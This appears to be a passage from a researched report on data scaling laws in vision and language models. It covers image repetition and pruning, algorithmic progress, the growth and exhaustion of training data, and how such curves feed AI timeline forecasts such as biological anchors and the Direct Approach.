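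| Collection | Full pool | Effect of training on a random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Maxar, satellite images | 51.2 million | 1.5% subset 3.1 points better at 200 million presentations |
| SATLAS, satellite images | 11.0 million | 6.25% subset 1.1 points better at 300 million |
| Ego4D, first-person video | 38.4 million | 6.25% subset 1.1 points better at 400 million |
| Waymo, driving | 5.8 million | Little difference |
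| nuPlan, driving | 25.5 million | Smallest subsets slightly worse in longer runs |
| YFCC15M, photographs | 14.8 million | Subsets of 25% or more within half a point of one another at 400 million |
| ImageNet, photographs | 1.3 million | Half the images 4.65 points worse at 100 million |

On Maxar, training on the small subset gave a score of 92.24%, compared with 89.12% for the full pool. The model saw each of the subset's 750,000 images about 267 times and each image in the full pool four times. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so a small sample could plausibly match the full pool, but its higher score is harder to explain. The team suggests that small subsets leave out some unhelpful images, but a random subset should leave out useful ones in the same proportion. The team trained each configuration only once, but chance is an unlikely cause because the advantage also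 appeared with smaller and larger models and with DINOv2.

Much of the gap depends on the scoring method. When the team trained a simple classifier on the same frozen features, the subset's lead shrank to 0.76 points. Between 50 and 400 million presentations, the full pool's similarity-based score fell from 90.15% to 88.53%, while its classifier score rose from 91.27% to 93.05%. The model was still learning useful features, but comparing images by similarity made poor use of them.

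The ranking can also reverse as training continues. After 20 million image presentations, training on half of ImageNet gave a score 0.93 points higher than training on all of it. After 100 million, the score from half was 4.65 points lower. A forecaster who relied on short runs would have wrongly concluded that the other half of the images did not help.

The team's formula for the score S is

S = L − a/C^α − p·[ln(1 + U)]^β·[ln(1 + R)]^γ

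C is the number of image presentations and U is the number of unique images the model has seen, both in millions. R is C/U, the average number of times the model has seen each image. L is the score's upper limit, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The first subtracted term shrinks as training continues. The second depends on the split between new images and repeats, so the formula can give a higher score for a smaller subset at the same C.

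The team fitted the constants to runs of up to 50 million presentations. For Maxar at 200 million, the formula then gives 91.8% for the small subset and 87.2% for the full pool. It ranks them correctly but makes the gap about half as large again as the real one. These are the average errors on all the longer runs, in points:

| Collection | Formula using presentations alone | Full formula | Full formula without the repetition factor |
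|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| SATLAS | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Ego4D | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Waymo | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| nuPlan | 0.28 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| YFCC15M | 1.29 | 2.24 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet | 5.07 | 9.48 | 3.92 |

On three of the seven collections, the full formula predicted results more accurately than the formula based only on presentations. On ImageNet, its average error was twice the effect of halving the data. Leaving out the repetition factor improved the predictions on five collections. The experiment is good evidence that the value of extra images varies between collections, but the formula is not yet reliable for predicting that value in longer runs.

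### What a repeat is worth

An older formula, devised for language models, converts repeats into an equivalent number of new examples:

U_eff = U·[1 + τ·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/τ))]

The constant τ sets how quickly repeats lose value. The Yerevan team fitted τ = 43 for nuPlan. At that value, ten passes over a collection are worth about as much as one pass over nine times as many different images. A hundred passes are worth about as much as one pass over 40 times as many, and the limit is 44 times, however many passes are made. On four of the seven collections, the fitted τ was 1,000, the highest value the team allowed, which makes a repeat almost as good as a new image.

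Repeated text loses its value sooner than repeated images. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four epochs. One likely reason is that iBOT crops, recolours and blurs each picture differently every time, so a repeat is never quite the same image. When the Yerevan team turned off the recolouring and blurring, accuracy on Maxar at 100 million presentations fell from 92.5% to 89.1%. Scores still rose with repetition, but each repeat was still cropped differently.

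### Choosing the best examples

If repeated or redundant images add little, a developer might do better by choosing images carefully. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) hoped to make error fall faster than a power law this way. They argued that error falls slowly because most new examples add little to what the model has already learned. They proposed pruning the training set by ranking the examples by difficulty and discarding some of them.

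"Beyond neural scaling laws" first analyses a perceptron, one of the simplest trainable classifiers. With randomly chosen examples, its error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the developer always keeps a fixed fraction, such as the hardest tenth, error drops quickly at first but then falls in inverse proportion again. If the developer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction as the pool grows, error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Keeping the hardest examples helps only when data is plentiful. With little data, it is better to keep the easy ones, because a model has to learn the basics before it can learn from outliers.

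The ranking also has to be very accurate. Sorscher and colleagues considered rankings from a model whose dividing line between the two classes was tilted away from the true one. With a tilt of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brought no further benefit, and with a tilt of 20 degrees, the limit was 46%.

In experiments with image classifiers, error fell faster than a power law on three datasets, including ImageNet. But ten ways of ranking ImageNet's images to decide which to discard gave very different results, and even the best could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

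The exponential curve also has the number of examples *kept* on its horizontal axis. Pruning saves training compute, and it can save labelling costs if the ranking needs no labels, but a developer still has to collect the full pool, which must grow faster than the pruned set.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which pruning helps. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) showed that methods that keep only the top-scoring examples usually do worse than random selection once they discard 70% or more of the data, because the remaining examples no longer resemble the data the model will be tested on. Beating the power law requires pruning this heavily. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) found in a theoretical model that keeping only hard examples beats keeping everything when data is abundant and its labels are accurate, but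 that keeping everything is best when data is scarce or labels are poor. On Maxar, three more elaborate selection methods scored within 0.2 points of a random subset of the same size after 50 million presentations.

Larger experiments on web data show that how strictly to filter depends on how long the model will train. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) started from 128 million image-text pairs and kept the 10% whose captions best matched their pictures. After seeing 128 million pairs, counting repeats, CLIP models trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 points higher, averaged over 18 tasks, than models trained on everything. Beyond about 450 million, when each filtered pair had appeared some 35 times, the models trained on everything did better. Filtering raises quality but leaves fewer unique examples, and that loss matters more as training gets longer.

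Mohri and colleagues found the same reversal in text. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters. A model with 15 million parameters always did better when trained on most of the filtered sets than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved a 330-million-parameter model.

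They estimate that an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens may become the better choice at around 10^30 operations of training compute. Their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of 24,000, and the direction of the effect is much better supported than the 10^30 figure.

### A shift and a change of slope

A better dataset or training method can move a scaling curve in two ways. Suppose it makes every image k times as effective. Replacing D with kD in the logarithmic formula gives

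A = a + b·log10(k·D) = a + b·log10(D) + b·log10(k)

A method that makes data k times as effective raises the whole logarithmic curve by b·log10(k) points and leaves its slope unchanged. With b = 3, a method that makes data ten times as effective adds three points once, and the next point still requires 2.15 times as much data as the developer already has. Under a power law, the same method multiplies the error by k^(−α) at every dataset size.

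A change of slope is worth more the further the data grows. If a new method raises the slope from b to b′, and the two methods perform equally at some starting amount of data, then after the data has grown by a factor r the new method makes it

k = r^((b′−b)/b)

times as effective. For a rise from 3 to 4, k is the cube root of r. The table gives points gained over the original method's starting score.

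| Data multiplied by | Original method, slope 3 | Slope 3, data ten times as effective | Slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 million | 18 | 21 | 24 |

The shift would look better in a small experiment, because the steeper curve takes a thousandfold increase in data to catch up. In Sorscher's theory, keeping a fixed fraction of the data eventually gives only a shift, while pruning a larger fraction as the dataset grows changes the shape of the curve.

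*Effective Frontiers* (2026) presents a theory in which the exponent for data rises if pruning removes much of the long tail of rare patterns. In the rare-concept model described earlier, raising s from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the exponent from 0.09 to 0.17, which reduces the data needed to halve the error from about 2,000 times the original amount to 64 times. But pruning also gives the trained model fewer chances to learn rare patterns, so the improvement may not carry over to a test that includes them.

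### Better methods for the same images

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much compute better methods save. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to separate the compute saved by better methods from the data saved. They used published results for 124 ImageNet models and modelled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one in compute and one in the number of training images. They assumed that each year of progress in methods multiplies effective compute by one fixed factor and effective data by another.

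They estimated that better methods halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95% interval from four to 25 months. Some timeline models have since used the nine-month figure. They also estimated that the effectiveness of data grew about 38% a year, compounded continuously, with an interval from −47% to 134%. At a slope of 3, growth at the central estimate would add about half a point a year, but the interval includes zero growth.

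The data estimate is weak, partly because the sample was small. In some trials, the fit gave unrealistic values for data unless Erdil and Besiroglu restricted them in advance. They also assumed that progress shifts the curves without changing their exponents, so they couldn't test whether newer methods had a better slope. The split between sources of progress also depends on which models they compared. From AlexNet in 2012 to a very large vision transformer, they attributed 42% of the improvement to methods, 44% to compute and 15% to data. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, which used the same amount of data, they attributed 65% to methods.

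### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026) ran a more direct test on language models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, newer text gave the same performance with 12.0 times less compute, and newer recipes did so with 3.7 times less. The two gains were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

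This is consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that most progress was on the compute side, because they asked whether newer methods need fewer images and counted every image equally. Patel and Han changed the content of the data and expressed its benefit as saved compute. A count of training examples would not show the benefit of better text, or of matching hashtags to ImageNet's categories, which made the same number of Instagram photographs more useful.

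The twelvefold gain may not last as models grow. Patel and Han point out that small models have little spare capacity for poor text, while large ones can absorb it, which is what Mohri and colleagues observed. Some newer collections also use classifiers trained to pick text that raises model performance, so part of the gain may come from a closer match to the tests. Small experiments may also miss some of the benefit of better training recipes, because many improvements to recipes keep very large training runs stable. Developers can apply better selection to existing text only so many times before they need new text, which is also in limited supply.

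### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that some methods change the slope. It compares Transformers, the design behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Four later refinements to the Transformer left its exponent almost unchanged, so they only shifted the curve.

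Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 2023 levels of compute and estimate that advances since the LSTM have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction comes from the move to Transformers and the better balance between model size and data found by the Chinchilla team, both of which help more as compute grows. The estimate is sensitive to the measured exponents because it extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers is a firmer result because it appeared in the experiments themselves.

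The reference model can also change the apparent rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters process each token. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The apparent rise occurs only because the models use more compute each year, since nothing new is invented during the series.

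Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an invented example to separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods need 2.5×10^25 operations to match them, so the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. Davidson expects the gap between the two estimates to be small for companies that make such comparisons every few months. It could be far larger for an estimate that spans a decade in which training compute grew many thousandfold.

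## Turning a data curve into dates

The logarithmic formula relates a score to an amount of data and contains no dates. To get a date, a forecaster has to add an estimate of how fast the data will grow. Suppose a developer's dataset grows g-fold every year, so that after t years it has D0·g^t images, where D0 is the starting number. Then

A(t) = a + b·log10(D0·g^t) = A0 + b·log10(g)·t

where A0 is the starting score. The logarithm cancels the exponential growth, and the score rises in a straight line by b·log10(g) points a year. If the data doubles every eight months, g is 2^(12/8), or about 2.83, and log10(g) is about 0.45. With b = 3, the score rises about 1.35 points a year, and a ten-point gain takes 7.4 years.

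Better methods add a second term. If they make each image h times as effective every year, then

yearly gain = b·log10(g) + b·log10(h)

Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate for h, which is uncertain, adds about 0.5 points a year and shortens the time needed to gain ten points to 5.4 years. This term applies only to a curve measured with one fixed method, such as Google's from 2017. A curve through the best models of successive years already includes improvements in methods, so adding the term would count them twice.

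The straight line also depends on the data growing exponentially. If the developer instead adds a constant c images each year, the score is

A(t) = A0 + b·log10(1 + c·t/D0)

Once the added images far outnumber the original ones, the score rises with the logarithm of time, so each further gain of b points takes about ten times as long as the one before. The table compares two developers who add the same number of images in the first year, again with b = 3.

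| Years | Points gained if data keeps growing 2.83-fold a year | Points gained if the first year's addition repeats every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 27.1 | 4.7 |

After two years the gap is only 0.7 points, which could be too small to detect on a noisy benchmark. But the second developer needs almost 1,200 years to gain ten points.

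### How fast datasets have grown

The best growth figures are for text. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), by a team mostly from the same group, fitted a trend to about 80 language models published since 2010 and found growth of 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3.0.

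The estimated growth rate of training data depends on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-3 (May 2020) has 370 billion training tokens and Qwen3 (April 2025) has 36 trillion, so the data grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the comparison ends instead with gpt-oss-120b, which came out just over three months after Qwen3 and is listed at 150 trillion tokens, the rate rises to 3.2-fold.

Growth in computing gives a rough check on how fast training data will grow. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, found that developers get the most from a training budget if data grows with the square root of compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so data would grow about 2.2-fold a year, the square root of five. Data growth will slow if developers can't keep expanding their computing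 at that rate.

A forecaster can't apply the text figures directly to vision. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) warns that only systems within the same field are comparable, because each field counts data in its own unit, such as images or words. Epoch AI gives no separate growth rate for images, and the collections described earlier allow only a rough estimate. The largest collections grew about 2.1-fold a year, from 300 million images in 2017 to 100 billion pairs in 2025. Measured from Facebook's 3.5 billion photographs in 2018, the rate is 1.6-fold. With b = 3, these rates give 0.95 and 0.6 points a year.

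Even these rates describe only a few record-setting experiments. In Epoch AI's list, ALIGN (2021) and PaLI (2022), two Google systems that learned from image-text pairs, each have 1.6 billion training examples, and DINOv3 (2025) used about 1.7 billion images.

### When the supply would run short

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much data exists, converting images and video into an equivalent number of text tokens.

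| Source | Estimated stock, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Text in Common Crawl | 130 |
| Text on all pages that search engines index | 510 |
| Text on the whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

The image figure is a rough estimate based on the couple of trillion photographs people take each year, assuming that this rate has held for ten years. Each image is counted as 30 tokens, a midpoint between estimates of about three and several hundred. For a vision forecast, dividing by 30 converts the figure back to about 10 trillion photographs. Most of them are probably on phones and in private accounts, so developers may be able to use far fewer.

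Ten trillion photographs is 100 times the largest collection in the experiments described earlier. If collections keep growing 2.1-fold a year from 2025, they will reach that size in 2031. If they double every eight months, they will reach it in 2029. If only a tenth of the photographs are usable, collections will reach that smaller total in 2028 at the slower rate and in 2027 at the faster one.

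The growth rate determines when the supply runs out, but not how much a developer can gain before then. For a stock of S images, the remaining gain is

b·log10(S/D)

If S/D = 100, the gain is 2b, or six points at a slope of 3. The gain is two points at L/16's last measured slope on ImageNet and nearly eleven at the slope on Dollar Street. If only a tenth of the photographs are usable, each gain is halved.

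After that, a developer would have to wait for people to take more real photographs. The estimate assumes that each year's photographs add a tenth of the initial stock, which is the case of constant additions. With b = 3, they would improve performance by about 0.12 points in the first year and 0.9 points over ten years.

Video could extend the supply. People upload about a trillion seconds of it to YouTube each year, so sampling one frame a second would yield another 10 trillion images in a decade, though many would be near-duplicates.

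Text may run short sooner. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after discarding low-quality pages and allowing for some repetition in training. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. This would happen earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than is optimal, which makes the models cheaper to run. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they will reach 300 trillion in late 2027, or at the end of 2026 if they grow 3.7-fold a year.

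Even a large error in the estimated stock of text moves these dates by only a few years. At 2.4-fold annual growth, ten times as much text would last 2.6 years longer. The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team later raised its estimate of the stock fivefold because carefully filtered web pages turned out to work better than curated text such as books and papers. It raised the estimate by another factor of two to five because models can train on the same text several times. Together these changes delay the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the forecast's four-year shift. The old forecast failed mainly because the team had been too strict about what counted as usable data.

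### What synthetic data changes

Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or simulator generates, removes the fixed limit on D. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to the number of high-quality words the researchers estimate are in Common Crawl.

Generated images may be worth less than real ones. If each is worth a fraction w of a real image, adding M of them to D real images raises the effective data to D + w·M. With w = 0.1, increasing the effective data tenfold takes 90 generated images for every real one. The developer would also have to pay to generate and train on them, so growth would be limited by compute instead of the supply of photographs.

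The value of w depends on whether anyone can check the output. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues described the evidence on synthetic data as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose variety and drift from real data, though mixing in human-made data reduces the problem. Synthetic data had worked best in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify an answer. AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, was trained only on synthetic data.

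For vision, this suggests that simulated scenes are a safer source of training data than pictures from an image generator, because the position of every object in a simulated scene is known. An image generator can supply extra pictures of rare things it already draws correctly, but not accurate pictures of a bird species missing from its training data.

### How far the date can move

The time to gain k points is

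T = k / (b·log10(g))

The slope and the growth rate are both in the denominator, so pessimistic values of the two compound. The table gives the year in which a score would be ten points higher than in January 2027.

| Slope b | Data grows 1.6-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2051 | 2040 | 2035 |
| 3 | 2043 | 2035 | 2032 |
| 5 | 2036 | 2032 | 2030 |

None of these inputs is extreme, yet the dates span 21 years. The errors are also lopsided. At 2.4-fold growth, a slope of 3 gives a wait of 8.8 years. A slope of 4 shortens the wait by 2.2 years, but a slope of 2 lengthens it by 4.4. A forecaster who reports only the central date therefore leaves out a long tail of later dates.

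The uncertainty about better methods is just as large. With a slope of 3 and 2.4-fold growth, the wait is 3.5 years at one end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for the effectiveness of data and 19 years at the other.

Most of the dates in the table also assume more photographs than exist. If the starting dataset has 100 billion images, only the bottom row, which requires 100 times as much data, stays within the estimated 10 trillion photographs in existence. The other rows require synthetic data, better methods or a steeper curve, and forecasters who rely on one of these should say which.

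### Twenty-seven million video frames

Researchers have made forecasts of this kind for about a decade, so we can check some of them. In *Learning Features by Watching Objects Move*, Pathak, Girshick and colleagues (2016) trained a vision model without human labels. They used an algorithm to pick out groups of pixels that move together in a video, which usually belong to one object. They then trained AlexNet to find the same object in a single frame.

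They had 1.6 million frames from 205,000 Flickr videos. To test the features, they froze the model's convolutional layers, which make up most of its depth, and measured object detection on PASCAL VOC. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of frames. They wrote that if this trend continued, training on about 27 million frames, from three to five million videos, would match pre-training on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

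This extended the line to 17 times as many frames. On one version of PASCAL VOC, the video model scored 40.3 and the ImageNet model 52.5. The forecast used another version of the test, but if the gap there was similar, the implied slope was about ten points per tenfold increase in frames. A slope of eight points would have doubled the requirement to 54 million frames. Pathak and colleagues gave no range, though they expected better algorithms to reduce the number.

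They gave no date either. Data that doubles every eight months grows 17-fold in 2.7 years, which points to the autumn of 2019. In November 2019, a Facebook team that again included Girshick published MoCo, a method that learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs without their labels. After fine-tuning, it beat label-based pre-training on PASCAL VOC detection.

The date would have been right for the wrong reason. MoCo closed the gap with a newer network and a different training task, using fewer images than Pathak and colleagues already had. Its result therefore did not show whether the original line would have stayed straight up to 27 million frames. There is some reason to doubt that it would have, because Goyal and colleagues found in the same year that two other label-free training tasks were too easy to make full use of 100 million images.

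### A plateau that depended on the axis

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin plotted the best ImageNet accuracy for each year. Accuracy jumped in 2012, when deep learning arrived, and then levelled off. Constantin concluded that progress was slowing as computers reached human accuracy, and that image recognition might be nearly solved.

Accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%, so in a follow-up that February, Constantin plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate instead. The points from 2010 to 2016 lay close to a straight line, apart from the jump. Constantin now expected "steady improvements in narrow AI performance, at least for a while".

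A power law predicts such a line. If error falls as D^(−α) and data grows g-fold a year, then

−ln E = −ln E0 + α·ln(g)·t

and error falls by the same percentage every year. The same holds for compute. Constantin took the line to mean that the return to each additional processor was roughly constant, but that doesn't follow. Each halving of the error takes the same multiple of the resources already in use, so the next processor is worth less than the last.

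The second forecast was right about the direction. Top-five error on ImageNet is the share of images for which all five of a model's best guesses are wrong. It fell from 16.4% for the winning competition entry in 2012 to about 3% for the winner in 2016, and the best model had reached 1.3% by 2020. But error fell about 35% a year over the first four years and only 19% a year over the next four. At the earlier rate, it would have reached 0.55% by 2020.

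A shortage of inputs probably wasn't the cause, since the compute used to train the largest models of all kinds grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019. The curve was probably flattening towards its floor, because when only 1.3% of answers count as wrong, mislabeled test examples can account for a large share of those errors.

The January post also found no clear sign that deep learning was beating the existing trend on language tasks. Google researchers introduced the Transformer that June, and no extrapolation of the earlier scores could have accounted for it.

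### The price of 5% error on ImageNet

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, forecast cost instead of dates. They collected 1,058 papers and compared the error of published models with the compute used to train them. On ImageNet, compute rose with about the ninth power of one divided by the error, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. The best model at the time had an error of 11.5%. They projected that reaching 5% would take 10^28 operations and cost about $100 billion.

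*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), a magazine article Thompson and colleagues published the next year, projected that the error would fall to 5% by 2025 if the trend of recent years continued. They did not expect anyone to pay for this, and argued that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept much slower progress.

The $100 billion figure depends heavily on the measure of compute. Counting the operations in each model gave the ninth power. A second measure, based on the processors used and how long they ran, gave roughly the fourteenth. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute under the ninth power and 116,000 times under the fourteenth. Only the fourteenth matches the published projection. Under the ninth, the cost would have been nearer $2 billion.

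The projection also left out improvements in methods. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of such improvements were worth a tenfold increase in compute, though they doubted that this applied fully to the best models. At that rate, improvements over the five years to 2025 would have cut the compute required about 46-fold.

They revised the paper in 2022, by which time the best model had an error of 9.0%. These are the changes in their projections, where the error on COCO is 100 minus the detection score:

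| Target | 2020 projection | 2022 projection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error | 10^28 operations, $100 billion | 10^26 operations, $1 billion |
| COCO, 30% error | 10^32 operations, $1,000 trillion | 10^23 operations, $1 million |

In two years, the projected cost fell a hundredfold for ImageNet and a billionfold for COCO. About two-thirds of the ImageNet drop, on a logarithmic scale, came from a better starting point, since roughly the same compute now gave an error of 9.0% instead of 11.5%. The rest came from a less steep curve, as the fitted power fell from about 14 to 10.8. The fitted power for COCO fell much more, from about 50 to 16. Better methods would not normally change the power that much in two years, so the first estimate was probably poor.

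Thompson and colleagues also fitted a formula in which ImageNet error falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, which is logarithmic scaling with compute in place of data. It explained 62% of the variation, compared with 71% for the power law. Cutting error from 9% to 5% would take about 16 times the compute under the logarithmic formula and 1,200 times under the power law fitted to the same measure. They were right to prefer the power law, but it fit only modestly better, and the two forecasts differ 75-fold.

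A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum criticised the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* for ignoring earlier research on scaling. The revised paper responds that experiments on a single family of models can make scaling look too good, because a steep curve may only mean that the small versions are bad. Extending the curve for the NASNet family to the compute of a much larger model would give an error of 6.85%, well below the actual record. That is a fair warning about forecasting from a curve like the 2017 one. But a curve drawn across the whole field mixes the effect of compute with the effects of data, methods and researchers' choices about which models to publish.

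By 2022, the 2025 date already looked too early. The error had fallen about 12% a year between the two versions of the paper, and at that pace it would have been about 6% in 2025 and reached 5% in 2027.

Developers did use as much compute as the revised projection required, but for other purposes. The largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's language model Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5×10^26 operations. That is about five times what Thompson and colleagues projected for 5% error on ImageNet. Companies were willing to pay for a general-purpose model they could sell, even at a cost that had looked prohibitive for a better image classifier.

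## Scaling curves in forecasts of transformative AI

The best-known forecasts of transformative AI do not extend a benchmark score. They estimate how much compute it would take to train a sufficiently capable model, then ask when a developer could afford that much. Data scaling matters to the first estimate, because compute grows with the number of examples the model trains on. The forecast date is the first year in which

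affordable compute × gain in efficiency since the base year ≥ compute required with the base year's methods

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, used the human brain as a guide to how much computing general intelligence needs. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and the report became the most influential timelines forecast of the early 2020s. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised its main calculation in *Biological Anchors*. It has five steps:

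1. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Cotra allowed ten times as many for a model built with 2020 methods, or 10^16 for each second of experience.
2. If each parameter accounts for about ten of those operations, the model has 10^15 parameters.
3. The number of training examples, D, grows as a power of the number of parameters, P. Cotra's central estimate was about D = 1.6×10^11·(P/10^12)^0.8, which gives 4×10^13 examples for this model.
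4. Each example lasts H seconds. H is the "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.
5. Multiplying 10^16 by 4×10^13 and by H gives 4×10^29·H operations. Cotra centred the estimate slightly higher, at about 10^30·H.

The third step involves data scaling, and the exponent relating data to parameters was uncertain. Learning theory suggests an exponent of 1. Kaplan's language-model results gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and results from Hestness and colleagues, which included image classifiers, gave 1.39. Going from 10^12 to 10^15 parameters multiplies the data by 13 with an exponent of 0.37, by 250 with 0.8 and by 15,000 with 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to Kaplan's results because Kaplan measured the data needed to reach a target performance, whereas Hestness and colleagues looked for the smallest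 dataset that a model could not overfit.

The horizon was even less certain. It might be one second for a model that learns by predicting the next word, or a billion seconds (32 years) for one that has to learn from the results of long research projects. According to Epoch AI, Cotra put 65% of the weight on versions of this calculation with short, medium and long horizons. Another 10% went to a version with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 10% to all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons, and 5% to the computation in one brain from birth to age 32. The last 10% allowed for all of these estimates being too low.

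Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. All three trends would eventually level off. The model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and an 8% chance that it would arrive before 2030.

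### Can a scaling law say how much data an ability needs?

A scaling law relates model size and data to loss, but it does not show how low the loss must be for a model to be useful. Critics of the third step objected that Cotra never starts from an ability and works out the resources needed to achieve it. Her calculation assumes a brain-sized model and works out how much data would make that size worthwhile, so the target is whatever a model of that size can do.

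Defenders reply that this follows from the form of the scaling law. Loss depends mostly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, so a large surplus of the other barely helps. If people can do something that a much smaller network could not, their brains must also have had enough data to benefit from the extra size.

This reply is weak because it depends on what counts as one data point. If a data point is one token, a model with 10^15 parameters might need 10^15 data points under the language scaling law. If it is everything the model processes in one pass, about a thousand tokens, the same model would need 10^12. The choice of unit changes the number of examples but not the exponent, and nobody knows which unit best matches a second of human experience. A forecaster can therefore use a scaling law measured on text or images to estimate how fast the data requirement grows with model size,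 but not the starting amount for a different kind of learner.

Even for language models, Cotra's central estimate now looks low. The Chinchilla paper recommends about 21 tokens per parameter for a model with 10^12 parameters, and increasing data in proportion to model size. A model with 10^15 parameters would then need about 2×10^16 examples, about 500 times Cotra's figure. A comment on Cotra's 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a reason to apply only part of this correction. Chinchilla's ratio makes the best use of compute, but an animal can double its data only by doubling its lifespan. Brains may therefore be larger relative to their data than an efficiently trained model would be.

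Cotra also assumed that collecting data would cost little compared with compute. According to a review posted with the draft, people who see data as the bottleneck can still use the framework by raising the requirement and replacing the trend in methods with a trend in data collection.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, criticised biological anchors as hard to test, because they forecast human-level AI without any intermediate milestones. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from the Chinchilla law:

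L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, L − E measures how much evidence each token gives a judge trying to tell the model's writing from a person's.

Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops at 9 to 1. Reaching that point takes ln 9, or 2.2 units of evidence, and the judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average movement towards the truth is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76. An ideal judge therefore needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens. People notice less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor s:

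k = 1.76·s/(L − E)

They assume that a model has mastered a task if an expert needs a very long sample to tell its work from a human's. The reverse need not hold, since a program can play Go superbly without playing like a person, so they treat the result as an upper bound on the compute required. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an earlier statement of the idea, put the requirement at 10^30 to 10^35 operations, with 10^40 as a hard upper limit.

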